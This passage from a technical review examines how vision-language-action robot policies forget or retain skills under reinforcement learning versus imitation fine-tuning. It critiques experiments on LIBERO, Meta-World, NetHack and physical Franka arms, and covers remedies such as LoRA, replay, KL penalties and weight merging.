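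They suggest that imitation did so badly on LIBERO-Goal because its tasks involve varied objects and movements, so little transfers between them. Another possible reason is that the tasks share a scene. If the policy no longer responds properly to the left-out instruction, it may do one of the nine trained tasks in that scene instead. On LIBERO-Object, every task is to put a grocery in the basket, so an imitation policy could sometimes succeed with a left-out object by repeating what it learned to do with the others.

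RL can also change how a policy does a task it already knows. In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, Li and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations of a robot grasping a can and placing it beside a pot. After RL, the policy pushed the can there instead. Pushing and grasping earned the same reward, so nothing in the objective favored the demonstrated method. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the policy could still grasp the can when pushing was impossible, and the success rate on the original task wouldn't show whether it had lost that ability.

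### How unfamiliar the held-out tasks are

Calling these tasks "unseen" overstates how new they are. The original OpenVLA-OFT model had a success rate of zero on LIBERO, so Li and colleagues first trained it on ten demonstrations per suite, one for each task. These apparently included a demonstration of the left-out task, which would explain why the policy already picked up the milk in 57.8 percent of attempts before the main training. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy keeps or improves a skill learned from a single demonstration.

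Hu and colleagues may have done something similar. They also used ten demonstrations to warm up the base policy for each of LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object. Each suite has ten tasks, so the warm-up may have included one demonstration of every task. They call success on held-out tasks "zero-shot", meaning success without training on the task. If the warm-up did include every task, the term is accurate only for the RL stage.

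The held-out tasks are also similar to the trained ones. In LIBERO-Spatial, a policy trained to pick up a bowl next to a ramekin has to pick up the same bowl from on top of the ramekin. In LIBERO-Long, one training task is to put alphabet soup and cream cheese in a basket, and one held-out task replaces the cream cheese with tomato sauce. In RoboCasa, the policy learns to turn on a faucet and is then tested on turning one off. Some held-out tasks are more distinct, such as putting a mug in a microwave, but the average doesn't show how performance on each task changed.

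This resemblance makes the gains from RL weaker evidence of generalization, because better grasping alone could improve several closely related tasks. It also makes imitation's losses more striking, because a policy that fails with the same bowl in a slightly different place has become very narrow. Of these tests, only the drawer experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues shows what RL does to skills far from the new task.

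### Imitation with and without old data

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues studied only imitation learning. They trained Pi-0 and GR00T N1.5, each with about 3 billion parameters, on the ten tasks of each LIBERO suite in sequence. Despite the title, both models lost much of their performance on earlier tasks when trained only on the current one. On LIBERO-Object, NBT was 69.6 points for Pi-0 and 75.2 for GR00T.

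The average success rates for these runs were 91.0 and 96.4 percent. These must have been measured right after training on each task, since a policy could hardly average over 90 percent at the end if success on earlier tasks had typically fallen by 70 points or more. The two models therefore learned their tasks well and then lost about three-quarters of that success. The losses were proportionally larger on LIBERO-10, where the scenes and goals vary more.

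This supports Hu and colleagues' finding that policies fine-tuned by imitation forget heavily when trained on one task at a time. It also shows that limiting which weights change doesn't prevent forgetting. Liu, Kim and colleagues used LoRA for Pi-0's language model and action head, but trained its vision encoder in full. They kept GR00T's vision and language parts frozen, so all of its forgetting came from changes to the action head. Adding EWC reduced Pi-0's NBT on LIBERO-Object only to 60.8 and slightly increased GR00T's.

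Replay worked much better. After each task, they saved 1,000 randomly chosen transitions (observation-action pairs), about 15 to 20 percent of the task's data. While training on a new task, they drew half of each batch from that task and half from the saved data. NBT on LIBERO-Object fell to −0.7 for Pi-0 and 0.4 for GR00T, and both models still learned new tasks almost as well.

They then tried smaller samples and compared the VLAs with small policies trained from scratch. The table shows average NBT on LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal, in percentage points.

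| Policy | 10 transitions saved per task | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0 | 58 | 12 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 75 | 18 | 2 |
| Small diffusion policy | 78 | 52 | 10 |
| Small transformer with a ResNet | 71 | 46 | 26 |
| Small vision transformer | 60 | 49 | 19 |

With 100 replayed transitions, about 2 percent of a task's data, the VLAs forgot far less than the small policies. Ten transitions were too few for any of the VLAs. The varied tasks of LIBERO-10 needed more replay, and GR00T's NBT there fell from 52.5 with 100 transitions to 5.9 with 1,000.

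In one case, success on earlier tasks rose during later training, by about 7 points for Pi-0 on LIBERO-10 with 1,000 transitions (an NBT of −6.8). Pi-0's success right after training was only 56.3 percent, so it still had much to learn, and replay gave it more practice. The gain may be delayed learning rather than a benefit from the new tasks.

Liu, Kim and colleagues credit pretraining for much of the VLAs' resistance to forgetting. To test this, they trained Pi-0's architecture from three starting points: the full Pi-0 model, the vision-language model without robot pretraining, and random weights. With 1,000 saved transitions per task, NBT was near or below zero for all three, but the randomly initialized version learned less. It averaged 65.5 percent success, against 86.3 for the full model and 89.9 for the version with only vision-language pretraining. Pretraining mattered more for retention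 when fewer transitions were saved.

Larger models also seem to forget less. Among versions trained from scratch, the smallest had an NBT of 11.0 and the largest −5.2. Replacing Pi-0's flow-matching loss with a squared-error loss made little difference, so the form of the imitation loss probably wasn't responsible for the good retention with replay.

### Whether the lost skills are gone

A network with a low success rate on a task may still retain some of what it learned about it. Liu, Kim and colleagues looked for such knowledge by swapping parts of Pi-0 between training stages. They used a replay buffer of only ten transitions so that the model would forget a lot.

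After Pi-0 had learned task $k$ and then task $k+1$, researchers combined the vision-language backbone from after task $k+1$ with the action head from before it, and the earlier backbone with the later head. On task $k$, both combinations did worse than the complete policy from before task $k+1$ but better than the complete policy from after it. Using the later backbone caused the larger drop. Most of Pi-0's forgetting therefore came from changes in how the backbone represented images and instructions, although changes in the action head contributed too. GR00T must have forgotten in a different way, because its backbone never changed.

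They then retrained the policy on task $k$ with all of that task's demonstrations, starting from the backbone saved after task $k+1$. They compared the number of training steps it needed to regain its earlier peak with the length of the original training, which had started from the backbone saved after task $k-1$.

| Suite | Retraining needed, Pi-0 | Retraining needed, small transformer |
|---|---|---|
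| LIBERO-Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
| LIBERO-Object | 6.7% | 180% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 6.2% | 33% |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5% | 187% |

Pi-0 originally trained for 10,000 steps per task but regained its peak performance after roughly 600 to 1,050 steps. The small transformer usually needed longer to recover than it had needed to learn the task the first time. Liu, Kim and colleagues conclude that Pi-0 had kept most of the relevant knowledge, whereas the small transformer had lost most of it.

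The experiment supports the view that much of the loss is reversible, but the model probably remembered less than the results suggest. The later backbone had trained on an additional task from the same suite, which could make any similar task easier to learn. Measuring how quickly it learned a task it had never seen would have separated this effect from memory. If Pi-0 reached its peak well before the end of the original 10,000 steps, comparing the retraining with the full 10,000 also makes recovery look faster than it was. The model was tested after only one later task, so the experiment doesn't show how much would survive a long sequence of tasks.

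This kind of retraining also requires old data, since it used the full set of demonstrations for the forgotten task. A user who has those demonstrations could have replayed some of them and avoided most of the loss. Still, the result changes how to interpret the near-zero scores for imitation in the other studies. A policy with 1.1 percent success on held-out tasks will fail at them until it is retrained, but that may take only a few hundred training steps.

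### Replay as the fairer comparison

Hu and colleagues define continual RL as a setting where the policy can't revisit earlier tasks. This restriction makes sense if a robot learns from experience that nobody stores, or if its users aren't allowed to keep the data. But someone who fine-tunes by imitation has had demonstrations of each earlier task, and saving 1,000 transitions from each takes little space. When such data exist, sequential imitation without replay is a weak baseline for judging RL.

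With replay, imitation appears to retain trained tasks about as well as RL does. Across the four LIBERO suites, Liu, Kim and colleagues found an average NBT of −1.6 for Pi-0 and 2.7 for GR00T. In Hu and colleagues' main RL runs on three suites, NBT ranged from −2.4 to 1.0. The two studies used different models, numbers of tasks and formulas for NBT, so these small differences can't establish which method is better. But the results do show that imitation with replay, like RL, can keep forgetting of trained tasks near zero.

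RL may still have an advantage on tasks outside the replay buffer. Liu, Kim and colleagues didn't measure held-out success, but the experiment by Li and colleagues suggests this. Their imitation policy trained on all nine tasks, which is similar to unlimited replay for those nine, but it still failed on most of the left-out tasks, while RL improved on them. Replay seems to protect the tasks whose data a user keeps, but not necessarily others.

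Users could store more data in the replay buffer. The base policies in these experiments had already trained on a few demonstrations from the benchmark, and replaying those might have been enough to preserve performance on the held-out tasks. To preserve skills from earlier pretraining, users would need a sample of the much broader data used there. The choice also depends on the time and data each method requires. On LIBERO-Spatial, Hu and colleagues' policy made more than 51,000 attempts while learning five tasks, which is feasible in simulation but would take a very long time on a physical robot.

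A direct comparison would train the same base policy by RL and by imitation with replay, then test both policies on trained and held-out tasks. Hu and colleagues came close, but they added replay only to RL.

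## When reinforcement learning also forgets, and what prevents it

In the RL runs that kept earlier skills, Hu and colleagues used large pretrained VLAs and changed their weights only through LoRA. When they removed either the large model or LoRA, the policy lost nearly all of its earlier skills, even though it was still trained with RL.

### Removing LoRA or the large model

In one run on LIBERO-Spatial, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to update all 7 billion weights of OpenVLA-OFT directly. In another, they replaced the VLA with a convolutional network of about 12 million parameters, first trained on 30 demonstrations. Both runs used the same five tasks and number of attempts as the LoRA run. The table shows success rates in percent. The "right after training" column is calculated from the final average and NBT, as in the earlier comparison with imitation.

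| RL run | Base policy | Right after training on each task | After all five | NBT | Held-out tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT with LoRA | 56.9 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 51.5 → 57.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all weights | 56.9 | 40.0 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 51.5 → 0.0 |
| Small network | 66.8 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 56.2 → 0.0 |

The small network lost 53.7 points of average success between the start and the end, although its NBT of 11.4 suggests only moderate forgetting. NBT excludes most of this loss because it measures only what a policy loses on a task after training on it. By the time training reached each of the last four tasks, success on that task had already fallen by an average of 63.4 points from the base policy's level. RL then failed to restore it, probably because GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce when a policy almost never succeeds. The network averaged only 22.2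 percent success right after training on each task, so its success could not fall much further.

The comparison doesn't show that size alone protects a policy, because the small network also had a different architecture and no pretraining on internet or large-scale robot data. Testing a 7-billion-parameter model with random initial weights, or a small one with broad pretraining, would help separate these factors.

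### Fisher energy

Hu and colleagues explain the large model's advantage by the number of directions in which its weights can move. If two directions in a space with $d$ dimensions are random, they are almost perpendicular when $d$ is large, so an update for a new task should barely disturb the old ones. To test this, they measured how far the new task's gradient points towards weights that matter for the pretraining tasks. Their measure, Fisher energy, is

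$$E_F(g) = \frac{\sum_d f_d\, g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}.$$

Here $g_d$ is the new task's gradient for weight $d$, and $f_d$ is the average squared gradient for that weight on the pretraining tasks, divided by the largest such value in the network. Near a minimum of the old tasks' loss, changing a weight with a large $f_d$ would raise that loss quickly. Suppose a network has two weights with $f$ values of 1 and 0.01. A gradient that changes only the second weight has an energy of 0.01, and one that changes both equally has an energy of 0.505.

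The average was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small network, which fits the explanation. But dividing by the largest value makes the two networks hard to compare. One unusually sensitive weight lowers the energy of nearly every gradient, and a network with billions of weights is more likely to contain one.

The argument from random directions is weaker still. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is only 0.0003 for the small network's 12 million weights. If gradients behaved like random directions, the small network wouldn't forget either. The large model's size also didn't prevent severe forgetting in the run without LoRA.

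### Uneven updates or large ones

Hu and colleagues tested whether LoRA works by keeping each update low-rank, so that it changes a layer in only a few directions. They raised the LoRA rank from 32 to 512 and measured the effective rank of each layer's update, which is roughly the number of directions it uses, and its nuclear norm, which adds up the size of the change over those directions.

| Training | Effective rank, mean over layers | Effective rank, standard deviation | Nuclear norm | NBT |
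|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All weights | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

Rank-512 LoRA spread its updates over almost as many directions as full fine-tuning but caused hardly any forgetting, so low rank can't be the main protection. Hu and colleagues instead point to the standard deviation of update rank across layers. In full fine-tuning, some layers received updates of very high rank, and the researchers think these updates overwrote what those layers had learned.

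A simpler explanation is that the learning rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning, which usually needs a lower rate than LoRA. The run kept the LoRA run's other settings, including a learning rate of 0.00002 and no KL penalty, and changed the weights nine to ten times as much, as measured by the nuclear norm. It also learned the new tasks poorly, which is consistent with unstable training. Success right after training on a task averaged 40.0 percent, below the base policy's 56.9 percent.

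A fair test would try several learning rates for full fine-tuning and compare runs that learn the new task equally well. Until someone does this, the ablation shows only that LoRA prevented forgetting in this recipe, not that RL on all the weights must cause it.

LoRA wasn't enough for every kind of policy. Hu and colleagues remark that VLAs with diffusion heads, among which they count the flow-matching Pi-0, often needed tighter constraints, such as a lower LoRA rank. They suspect that these heads drift more easily because they are very expressive and train on a continuous denoising objective, but they didn't test this systematically.

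### PPO on a whole VLA

In an earlier experiment, researchers found that RL could damage a VLA even when they replayed old data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning*, attached a small action head to BLIP-2, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the policy to imitate 50 demonstrations of each of 25 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They then trained it with PPO on five new variations, one at a time, and trained it on the original demonstrations again after each.

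The paper's method, iRe-VLA, alternates between two stages. During RL, it freezes the vision-language backbone and trains only the action head. It then trains the backbone and the head together to imitate the original demonstrations and the successful attempts from RL. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Policy | Original 25 tasks | Five new RL tasks | Ten unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
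| Before RL | 83 | 41 | 51 |
| PPO with replay | 69 | 35 | 39 |
| iRe-VLA | 83 | 89 | 80 |

PPO lowered average success even on the tasks it was training the policy to do. On the five original tasks in Franka Kitchen, another simulated benchmark, average success fell from 76 to 51 percent with PPO but rose to 90 percent with iRe-VLA. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy RL gradients, which they say damage the backbone's pretrained representations.

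They describe the PPO baseline as fine-tuning the full model, but their architecture section says they adapt the backbone through LoRA. If the baseline also uses LoRA, then combining a large pretrained model, on-policy RL and LoRA doesn't guarantee retention. Liu, Gao and colleagues trained OpenVLA successfully with PPO and LoRA, but their model had already learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. BLIP-2 had no robot pretraining before the 25 tasks, and its action head started from scratch. PPO's critic also starts untrained, so its early advantage estimates can be poor. Any of these factors could explain the collapse.

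When Guo and colleagues froze the backbone during the imitation stage as well as the RL stage, performance fell, presumably because the small head couldn't learn everything the new tasks required. Their method therefore protects the backbone from RL gradients but still lets it learn from the behaviors found during RL.

The researchers also tested the method on a physical arm, with a different RL algorithm that reuses stored data. About an hour of RL per new object raised success at picking up eggplants or carrots from 35 to 80 percent, and success on the original tasks stayed stable. Their local computer could not run RL on the whole model, so they could not compare these results with RL on an unfrozen model.

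### Skills in states the policy stops visiting

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which predates most of the work on VLAs, describes how RL can erase a skill that the new task requires. Suppose a robot can already pick up an object but can't open a drawer, and the new task is to open a drawer and take out the object. At first, the robot never reaches the object. RL changes the network to make the robot better at opening the drawer, and the same changes can destroy its ability to pick up objects. If they do, the robot has to relearn that skill once it can open the drawer.

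Training on the policy's own attempts doesn't prevent forgetting. The policy gradient tends to make small changes in the situations the policy visits, but it doesn't directly limit changes elsewhere. The bound by Luo and colleagues raises the same concern because it depends on the KL divergence in old-task situations.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested a simulated arm that had to hammer a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one attempt. The pretrained policy could do only the last two. During ordinary RL fine-tuning, it lost those skills early and learned the full sequence no better than a network trained from scratch. When the known tasks came first, the policy practiced them from the start and did not forget them. This supports the explanation that the policy forgets skills because it doesn't visit the states where it needs them.

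The arm experiment used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns from a buffer of past attempts, so it doesn't test strictly on-policy RL. But something similar happened with a version of PPO in the dungeon game NetHack. The pretrained policy, which had learned by imitating a strong game-playing program, scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level, so it got little practice on deeper levels. After ordinary RL fine-tuning, it scored 647, below the 776 scored by a policy trained from scratch.

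The small network in the LIBERO experiment fits this pattern, because it lost skills on later tasks before it could practice them. Wołczyk and colleagues found that larger networks controlling the arm didn't clearly forget less, but they tested only networks with two to four layers of up to 1,024 units each. They didn't test LoRA or models with over a billion parameters. Their results show that RL can cause severe forgetting, but we can't use them to predict how much a pretrained VLA will forget.

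### Restricting the weights

LoRA is the easiest remedy to adopt, since most VLA users already need it to save memory. It also doesn't seem to restrict RL much. A success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, so the roughly 51,000 attempts on LIBERO-Spatial supplied at most about 51,000 bits. Hu and colleagues compare this with the roughly 100 million trainable parameters in rank-32 LoRA and conclude that capacity isn't the limit. A demonstration gives information at every step, which may be why LoRA can restrict imitation more.

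Freezing whole parts of the network is stricter. It preserves the frozen representations exactly, but training can still make the rest of the network worse at using them for earlier tasks. GR00T forgot heavily in the imitation experiments by Liu, Kim and colleagues, even though its backbone was frozen.

A gentler version, SLCA, gives the backbone a lower learning rate than the action head. When Hu and colleagues added it to RL, the average NBT over three LIBERO suites was −1.2, but the policy gained 15.1 points on its trained tasks, compared with 22.9 for plain sequential RL. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a related split within LoRA, where one set of weights learns new skills quickly and another consolidates older skills slowly.

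### Penalties for changing the policy's behavior

A KL penalty constrains the policy's actions rather than its weights. During RL, a frozen copy of the old policy processes the same images, and the loss grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from the copy's. How well this prevents forgetting depends on which situations the penalty covers.

Wołczyk and colleagues compared two methods that apply KL(old, new) in different states. Kickstarting applies it in states from the current policy's attempts. The second method, which they call behavioral cloning because the new policy imitates the old one, applies it in stored states from the old tasks. In NetHack, kickstarting raised the final score from 647 to 10,588, and behavioral cloning raised it to 7,610. EWC, which penalizes weight changes, reached only 3,976.

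On the robot sequence, kickstarting failed completely. The old policy couldn't use the hammer, so keeping the new policy close to it in states that required the hammer prevented learning. Behavioral cloning constrained the new policy only in the stored states, leaving it free to change in the hammer states, and the arm completed all four stages in 80 percent of attempts. Even 100 stored samples preserved much of the benefit, although success on the known tasks dropped further early in training.

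A KL penalty on current attempts therefore suits a policy that is already roughly right in the states it visits. Protecting skills used in other states requires data from those states. Kickstarting requires keeping a frozen copy of the old model in memory and running it on each training batch, while behavioral cloning requires stored data and extra training examples. Both methods can preserve bad behavior if the old policy was poor.

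### Combining RL with demonstrations

An added imitation loss can also use demonstrations of the new task, but then it serves mainly to speed up learning. For example, Poyarkov and colleagues guided PPO with either a fading KL penalty or a fading imitation loss. The table adds the success rates of these runs, in percent, on the semantic tests and averaged over all 15 changed conditions.

| Training | Simulation steps | In-distribution | Semantic tests | All changed conditions |
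|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 million | 75 | 62 | 64 |
| PPO | 2 million | 92 | 75 | 77 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93 | 76 | 77 |
| PPO with imitation loss | 1 million | 91 | 73 | 74 |

The reduction in simulation steps does not account for the work of collecting the demonstrations and training the imitation policy. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty worked better than the imitation loss because the imitation policy gives a probability for every action, whereas a demonstration gives only one action. The penalty also applies in the states the RL policy reaches, which may differ from the demonstrated ones.

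Keeping the penalty at full strength throughout gave 86 percent success in-distribution and 75 percent under changed conditions, so fading it out was slightly better and also saved computation. At half the initial strength, success under changed conditions was 63 percent, about the same as without a penalty. At one-sixth, it was 52 percent, though with so few training seeds the drop may be noise.

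None of these tests measured earlier skills. The penalty also kept the policy close to a model that had just specialized in the new task, so it could have passed on some of the forgetting that imitation causes. To protect pretrained skills, the penalty would need to keep the policy close to the base policy instead, preferably on images and instructions from other tasks.

### Replay during RL

Replay is easy to add to an algorithm such as Soft Actor-Critic, which already learns from a buffer. Wołczyk and colleagues kept examples from the old tasks in the buffer, and this worked well on the robot sequence, though not as well as behavioral cloning. PPO and GRPO need fresh attempts by the current policy, so researchers usually add an imitation loss to use old data.

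Hu and colleagues tested two versions of replay. Expert replay trains the policy to imitate stored demonstrations. Dark experience replay needs no expert, because it stores the policy's own earlier interactions and trains the new policy to reproduce the scores the earlier one gave each action. Neither improved on plain sequential RL overall. Replay also did not help PPO in the iRe-VLA experiment, but there it was applied only after each RL stage, when the damage had already happened.

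Replay needs storage that grows with the number of tasks, and the old data may not be available at all. *CRL-VLA* (2026), a paper on continual RL for VLAs, notes that replay has scaled poorly in some robot benchmarks. Replay also requires choosing how much old data to mix in. Hancock and colleagues point out that finding a good ratio of robot data to ordinary image-and-text data can take many training runs and tests on real robots.

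### Merging the old and new weights

Weight merging works after training has finished. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, call their version RETAIN. It averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

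With $\alpha = 0.5$, the merged policy keeps half of every weight change. For a sequence of tasks, each round of fine-tuning starts from the merged weights, so each merge shrinks only the latest change.

Yadav and colleagues developed RETAIN for imitation. They fine-tuned a version of Pi-0 on a physical arm with about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and about 100 of putting plates in a rack. Ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, freezing the language backbone and mixing in pretraining data all gave policies that worked well in the training scene but averaged only 30 to 50 percent success in changed scenes. RETAIN succeeded in over 60 percent of attempts with the plates and close to 80 percent with the whiteboard. On 44 other tasks, it did about as well as the base policy. RETAIN worked best when the fine-tuning data also included pretraining data.

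Merging needs no extra computation when the robot runs, but it requires the old weights and a good value of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is too small, the merged policy can't do the new task. Yadav and colleagues chose the value by testing on one changed scene, then used it in two others. The benefit grew when they pretrained the base policy on more robot data, and it was smaller in LIBERO, where the base policy had seen only 5,300 demonstrations. In LIBERO, merging just the language backbone worked about as well as merging everything. They say they don't fully understand why merging helps.

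### The remedies compared under RL

The table gives the average results, in percentage points, across LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Long for the six methods that Hu and colleagues added to sequential RL.

| Method | Gain on trained tasks | NBT | Change in held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential RL | 22.9 | −0.4 | +4.9 |
| Separate LoRA adapter per task | 21.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
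| Expert replay | 20.7 | 1.6 | +1.6 |
| Dark experience replay | 18.2 | 2.1 | +3.4 |
| Lower learning rate for the backbone (SLCA) | 15.1 | −1.2 | +4.0 |
| EWC | 13.3 | 0.5 | +3.3 |
| Weight merging (RETAIN, α = 0.5) | 11.1 | 1.8 | +2.9 |

Merging kept about half of the weight changes and about half of the gain. In the imitation experiments, scaling back the update reduced overfitting to a narrow set of demonstrations. Here RL had done little damage for merging to undo, so the main effect of merging was to reduce the gain.

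The same reservation applies to the other remedies, so the table is weak evidence of how well they would work when a policy does forget. Adding each of them to full fine-tuning, or to PPO on the BLIP-2 policy, would be more informative. The test tasks would also need to be less familiar to the model. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) warns that VLA pretraining data often include the standard benchmarks, so a high retention score may partly reflect skills the model had already memorized.

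## Physical robots and the imitation of RL-collected data

RL fine-tuning differs from imitation in both its learning rule and its training data. Researchers can separate the effects of the two by training one policy with RL, recording its successful attempts, and training a second policy to imitate them. If the second policy generalizes as well as one fine-tuned directly with RL, most of RL's advantage comes from the data. Two teams have trained policies this way on physical robots, partly because RL takes less compute on a small network than on a whole VLA.

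### Learning from a specialist's attempts

In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a Franka Panda arm with a camera on its wrist. For most tasks, they gave a small specialist policy 20 demonstrations and trained it with RL on the robot, with occasional human corrections, until it succeeded every time. This took one to three hours. They then recorded the specialist's successes and fine-tuned OpenVLA to imitate them, and did the same with Octo, an open-source robot policy with a diffusion head. For comparison, they fine-tuned both models on an equal number of successful human demonstrations.

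The RL data worked better on every task. When the robot had to pick up an object and put it in a bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with RL data and 16 of 20 with human demonstrations. When the robot had to grasp a part and insert it into a board, OpenVLA succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with RL data and 12 of 20 with human demonstrations. For that task, Xu and colleagues used RL data only for the insertion and human demonstrations for the rest.

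The advantage carried over to new conditions. Xu and colleagues trained OpenVLA to plug in USB, Ethernet and VGA connectors, then tested it on four other types. With RL data it succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts, more than twice the rate with human data. On USB-C, one of the new types, more human data narrowed the gap, but success leveled off at 90 percent even with 900 demonstrations, while 150 RL episodes gave a perfect score.

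The specialists performed poorly when the scene looked different. With a different object and tabletop, the pick-and-place specialist's successes fell from 20 in 20 attempts to 1, while OpenVLA trained on its data succeeded 10 times. RL had made the specialist reliable but not robust to such changes, so OpenVLA's better result probably comes largely from its pretraining.

### Better actions or more varied states

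Both versions of OpenVLA learned by imitation, so the learning rule can't explain the difference between them. But the RL data may contain better actions and more varied states than the human data, and the specialist may behave more consistently than a person. The specialist also acts on the same wrist camera view as OpenVLA, whereas a person can use information that the camera doesn't show.

Xu and colleagues separated the effect of actions from the effect of states on a board-insertion task with a 1.5-millimeter tolerance. They kept the states from the human demonstrations but replaced each action with the specialist's. With 25 to 75 trajectories, this improved success by more than 50 percent and closed most of the gap to the full RL data. Better actions therefore accounted for most of the benefit on this task, and different states for the rest. Near the hole, most of the specialist's movements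 pointed towards it, while many of the human movements were close to zero.

Liu, Gao and colleagues had instead credited RL's robustness in simulation mainly to its wider coverage of states. Both explanations could be right, because inserting a part depends on precise movements, while recovering from a disturbed start depends on experience with similar positions.

A second robot experiment shows how much the states can matter. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, also used a Franka arm. They first fine-tuned Pi-0 on 200 human demonstrations. They then froze it and used RL to train a small network that adds a correction to each of its actions:

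$$a = a_{\text{Pi-0}} + a_{\text{correction}}.$$

During data collection, Pi-0 acted alone for a random number of steps before the correction network took over. The recordings therefore show how to recover from situations that Pi-0 gets into. This resembles DAgger, with an RL-trained expert in place of a human one.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Pi-0 further on 200 of these recordings, 200 human demonstrations, or 200 successes by an ordinary RL specialist. The table shows the number of successes in 30 attempts. They didn't report how the model trained on the ordinary specialist's data performed in the cluttered scenes.

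| Training data | Insert peg | Pick up blue cube | Blue cube, cluttered scene | Red cube, cluttered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 30 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Ordinary RL specialist | 30 | 16 | | |
| Pi-0 followed by corrections | 30 | 30 | 28 | 20 |

In a typical failure, the robot pushed the cube into a corner and the gripper got stuck. Neither the human demonstrations nor the ordinary specialist's data included such positions. Success in RL therefore wasn't enough to make the specialist a good teacher, because the data also had to cover the learner's mistakes.

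The results in clutter are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem. The policy trained on human data did about as well in clutter as in the clean scene, so the policy trained on RL-collected data leads there mainly because it is better at picking up cubes. The RL-data policy also lost a third of its successes when the cube was red, while the human-data policy lost none.

### Tasks outside the new data

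Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Pi-0 on part of a set of 90 simulated LIBERO tasks and tested it on the rest. Each cell below gives the success rate (%) on trained tasks, then on unseen tasks.

| Share of tasks in training | Human data | Pi-0 followed by corrections | Pi-0's own successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.6 / 21.4 | 94.1 / 24.4 | 52.3 / 5.6 |
| 30% | 82.9 / 24.0 | 96.8 / 25.9 | 19.8 / 1.5 |
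| 60% | 82.9 / 28.6 | 87.2 / 28.3 | 50.6 / 6.2 |
| 80% | 80.3 / 25.6 | 86.4 / 26.8 | 42.3 / 3.1 |

The recordings with corrections beat human data by 4 to 15 points on trained tasks, but the two were within 3 points on unseen tasks. The RL-collected data therefore improved the skills it covered but helped little on other tasks. In the LIBERO experiments by Li and colleagues, however, direct RL had a large advantage over imitation on tasks left out of training. The two studies used different models and task splits, so the difference in results is only weak evidence that the learning rule matters.

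Xiao and colleagues suggest that their data make Pi-0 forget less because the recorded behavior stays close to what Pi-0 already does. They cite *RL's Razor* but didn't measure forgetting, and the table has no score for Pi-0 before this fine-tuning. Their explanation also fits poorly with the last column, where training on Pi-0's own successes, the data closest to its existing behavior, gave the worst results on both trained and unseen tasks. Perhaps Pi-0 succeeded only from easy starting positions and so had little to learn from its own recordings.

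### RL in simulation, real demonstrations alongside

Unlike those two teams, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, fine-tuned the VLA itself with RL. They also tested imitation of RL rollouts. They ran RL in simulation, where it is easier to run many attempts, and tested the resulting policies on a physical Franka arm.

Their training has two stages. First, the policy imitates 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones for each task. A program called MimicGen generates the simulated demonstrations by varying replays of the real ones. The policy then practices in ManiSkill with PPO while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations:

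$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{real}}).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the real demonstrations constrain the policy. Earlier experiments used an added imitation loss to preserve performance on other tasks, but here it preserves the policy's ability to do the same task outside the simulator.

The four tasks are putting an object in a bowl, pushing whichever of three cubes the instruction names, opening a drawer, and closing a drawer. The table shows the average success rate on the physical robot, as a percentage.

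| Training | OpenVLA | Pi-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real demonstrations | 9.1 | 26.7 |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0 | 45.9 |
| The same imitation, then RL in simulation | 64.0 | 66.1 |

The cube task also tests language grounding, because a policy that picked a cube at random would succeed at most a third of the time. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.7 percent of attempts after imitation on both kinds of data and 68.3 percent after RL, so both versions must have used the instruction. Pi-0.5 succeeded in only 18.3 percent of attempts, even after RL.

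The real demonstrations were essential. Pi-0.5 put the object in the bowl in 81.3 percent of attempts after the full training. Removing the real-data loss from the RL stage lowered this rate substantially, and removing real data from both stages reduced it to 6.3 percent. Shi and colleagues say the real-data loss protects against catastrophic forgetting, but their results only show that it protects performance on the target task with real images and physics, since they didn't test other tasks learned earlier.

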